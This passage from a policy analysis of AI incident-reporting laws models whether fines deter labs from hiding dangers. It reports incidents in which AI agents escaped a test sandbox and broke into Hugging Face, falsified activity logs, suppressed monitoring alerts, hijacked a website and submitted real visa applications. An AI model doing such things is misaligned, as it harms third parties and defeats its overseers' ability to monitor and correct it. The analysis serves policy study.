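| False reports | Same maximum, with a good-faith exception | Same maximum, with a good-faith exception | Same maximum for misleading answers to the Commission | General laws on deception and fraud |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets | No AI-specific statute |
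| Reward for prompt reports | None | None | None fixed | Task force has urged agencies to limit liability |

### What the fines are worth

A lab has no financial reason to lie, even without payment from the regulator, once the chance of catching the lie reaches V/(V + F), where V is the lab's gain from the lie and F is the fine. The table below shows that chance for three values of V. The European column assumes a lab with $20 billion in annual sales, whose maximum fine would be $600 million.

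| V ($ millions) | California, F = 1 | New York, later violation, F = 3 | EU, F = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 77% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 63% |

Only the American maximums and the 3% rate come from the laws; the range for V and the lab's sales are guesses. The figures also assume that the authorities would impose the maximum fine, which they are rarely required to do, and that a lie counts as one violation. A lab that hid an incident might break several provisions at once. With five violations, California's F would be $5 million, and the required chance for a V of $100 million would still be 95%.

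The cuts in the American fines made little difference for large secrets. Under California's original maximum of $10 million, keeping a lab with a $100 million secret honest would have required a detection rate of 91% instead of 99%, and the state is unlikely to achieve either. The cut mattered more for a $10 million secret, where the required rate rose from 50% to 91%.

The formula also assumes that a lab loses all of V when it is caught. SB 53 gives California no power to delay or withdraw a model, so that loss would have to come from customers, courts or another government. If the lab is caught only after it has earned half of its $100 million, the required detection rate is 100/(50 + F). California's fine then can't deter lying even if the state catches every liar, while the European fine can deter it at a detection rate of 15%. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw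 a model, which makes the assumption of a total loss more realistic in Europe.

For a lab that sells in all these markets, the European fine therefore provides nearly all of the deterrent against hiding a fact, but only if European law requires the lab to report that fact.

### What investors add

Labs that list their shares take on further duties. Merken and Scarcella explain that a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident, and its likely effect on the company's finances, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. US securities law also lets investors sue over material falsehoods in the documents a company files to sell its shares. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026, according to Hoefer's article.

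Such lawsuits could raise F far above California's maximum. If investors could recover $1 billion from a lab that had gained $100 million by hiding a danger, disclosure would become the lab's better financial choice once the detection rate reached 9%. The $1 billion is another guess, but investors in a large company can easily lose that much in a day.

However, securities law protects investors, not the public. For the lab in the example, a danger that could cost it $100 million would take only half a percent of annual sales, so the lab might reasonably call it immaterial. The four-day rule was written for attacks on a company's own systems and may not cover an agent that attacks someone else's. The disclosure is also public, so a lab that must tell investors about a danger loses the benefit of telling a regulator in confidence, and an honest report hurts the lab more.

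### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

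California's law did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state. A deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth kind of incident, deception, is less clear. KQED writes that the law excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only tests designed to elicit deception against the lab's controls, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents also falsified parts of their activity logs, and the state could have argued that this deception raised catastrophic risk. The decision shows how much depends on the phrase "materially increased", which the lab interprets first.

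OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. One possible gap is that the Act regulates models that companies place on the market, and one of the models involved was still unreleased.

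The case fits the formula, but it is a weak test. Once Hugging Face had found the break-in and begun to investigate, OpenAI faced a high chance of exposure if it stayed silent. If that chance is 80%, a penalty of only $25 million is enough to induce a lab with $100 million at stake to disclose. OpenAI might also have disclosed the incident for other reasons, such as to protect its reputation or warn other labs, and one case isn't enough to separate these motives.

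### What disclosure cost OpenAI

The announcement caused OpenAI considerable legal trouble. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a group of 15 states demanded answers from the company.

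California sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, and alleging that it misled the public about its safeguards. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

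California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nobody yet knows how large that makes F. The fines would total $400,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled users.

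Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Boone notes that the attorney general cited the company's October report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its later research on how hard capable models are to supervise. The state may well be right to sue, and a court will decide whether OpenAI misled anyone. But other labs can see that what they publish about their failures may be cited in a complaint against them, which creates the same ratchet effect through a court instead of a regulator.

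### Incidents that came out late

OpenAI has published accounts of other incidents. According to California's complaint, as Xinhua summarises it, the company acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had made only 27 public. The unpublished incidents may have been trivial, still under investigation or embarrassing. Still, the gap suggests that investigators can learn more by asking than by waiting for a lab to publish, even when the lab is unusually open.

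Mission Local notes that Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. The delay doesn't show whether OpenAI was hiding the incident or hadn't noticed it.

A lab can easily fail to notice an incident. Hoefer describes one of Anthropic's, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic found out in late September and told the police in early October. A fine for late reporting could have brought that notice forward by a week or two at most, because Anthropic didn't know about the incident for most of the delay. A fine for poor monitoring might have brought it forward by more.

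Anthropic also told the government about a model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic probably risked little by reporting this, since the episode did almost no damage and did not stop the company from selling a product.

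These cases show that labs report some incidents without a legal duty to do so, and that victims and investigators reveal others. They don't show how often labs conceal dangers, because nobody can count the incidents that stayed secret. We can't estimate p from them either. They are also limited evidence about the situation that matters most in the theory, where a lab finds a serious danger in a model it is about to sell, because almost all of them concern accidents during testing in which an outsider held part of the evidence.

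Outsiders can spot a missing document much more easily than a false one. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September of releasing models without the risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group had made a similar accusation in February, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. When a document is missing, the probability of detection, p, is close to one, but the state may not act.

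### Proposals for better reporting

Several groups want to widen the duty to report. GovAI, a research organisation, recommends covering near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, though only for serious conduct such as breaking through another company's security to reach confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) notes that the company supported the law only after the governor signed it.

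These changes would raise F from nothing to $1 million for events that California now ignores. Under the formula, that increase barely affects a lab with $100 million at stake. But the formula assumes that a lab considers only its financial gains and losses, and many companies obey a clear rule even when breaking it would cost them little. A wider duty would also give employees a definite violation to report, and California's whistleblower protections would apply because they cover violations of SB 53.

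GovAI's proposals on evidence would do more to raise p. GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on what data a lab must preserve. Tracing would help most in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where a victim knows it was attacked but not by whom. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents. Mission Local reports that in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited the outside researchers to 18 days of events, and that they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were.

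A lab may also be less willing to report an incident if doing so triggers an independent investigation. The state should therefore investigate incidents it discovers itself at least as thoroughly as those that labs disclose.

In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's approach of letting labs design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Better evaluation would raise p and, unlike tracing, could reveal a dangerous model before release. But the state would need evaluators with good access to the labs, and SB 53 doesn't require labs to let any evaluators in.

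| Proposal | Main effect on the lab's choice |
|---|---|
| Cover near misses, training, testing and internal use (GovAI; OpenAI in part) | Raises F where it is now zero |
| Trace agents and preserve data (GovAI) | Raises p |
| Investigate serious incidents independently (GovAI) | Raises p, but can make reporting costlier |
| Build up government evaluation (Carnegie) | Raises p |
| Pilot safe harbors (GovAI; Kolt and colleagues) | Lowers the cost of reporting |
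| Take refundable deposits (Kolt and colleagues) | Raises F |
| Require repair plans and share lessons (GovAI) | Makes reporting costlier, but prevents repeats |

The deposits come from a 2024 proposal by Kolt and colleagues for a voluntary reporting scheme. Labs would pay up front and get their money back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. With California's $1 million fine alone, keeping a lab honest about a $100 million secret would take a 99% detection rate. If the lab also stood to lose a $200 million deposit, 33% would be enough. A voluntary scheme couldn't make a reluctant lab pay the deposit, so a legislature would have to require it.

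None of these proposals pays R in cash. Safe harbors come closest, and they may be the most useful change for accidents like those of 2026. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a lab $10 million in delays and $20 million in lawsuits and official penalties, and that a lab caught hiding it bears the same costs plus a $1 million fine. The lab will report only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is at least 97%. If a safe harbor removes the $20 million for labs that report promptly, that threshold falls to 32%.

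The same safe harbor helps a lab much less if reporting a dangerous model would lose it $100 million in sales. The required chance falls only from 99% to 83%, because the lab's main loss comes from the delay, which legal protection doesn't shorten.

A safe harbor could also bar the state from fining a lab on the basis of a report it filed promptly, while leaving victims free to sue for compensation. The state could also send the reports to an agency that doesn't bring cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design questions. California's reports already go to an emergency office rather than the attorney general, but the law would have to stop that office from passing them on for use against the labs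 that filed them.
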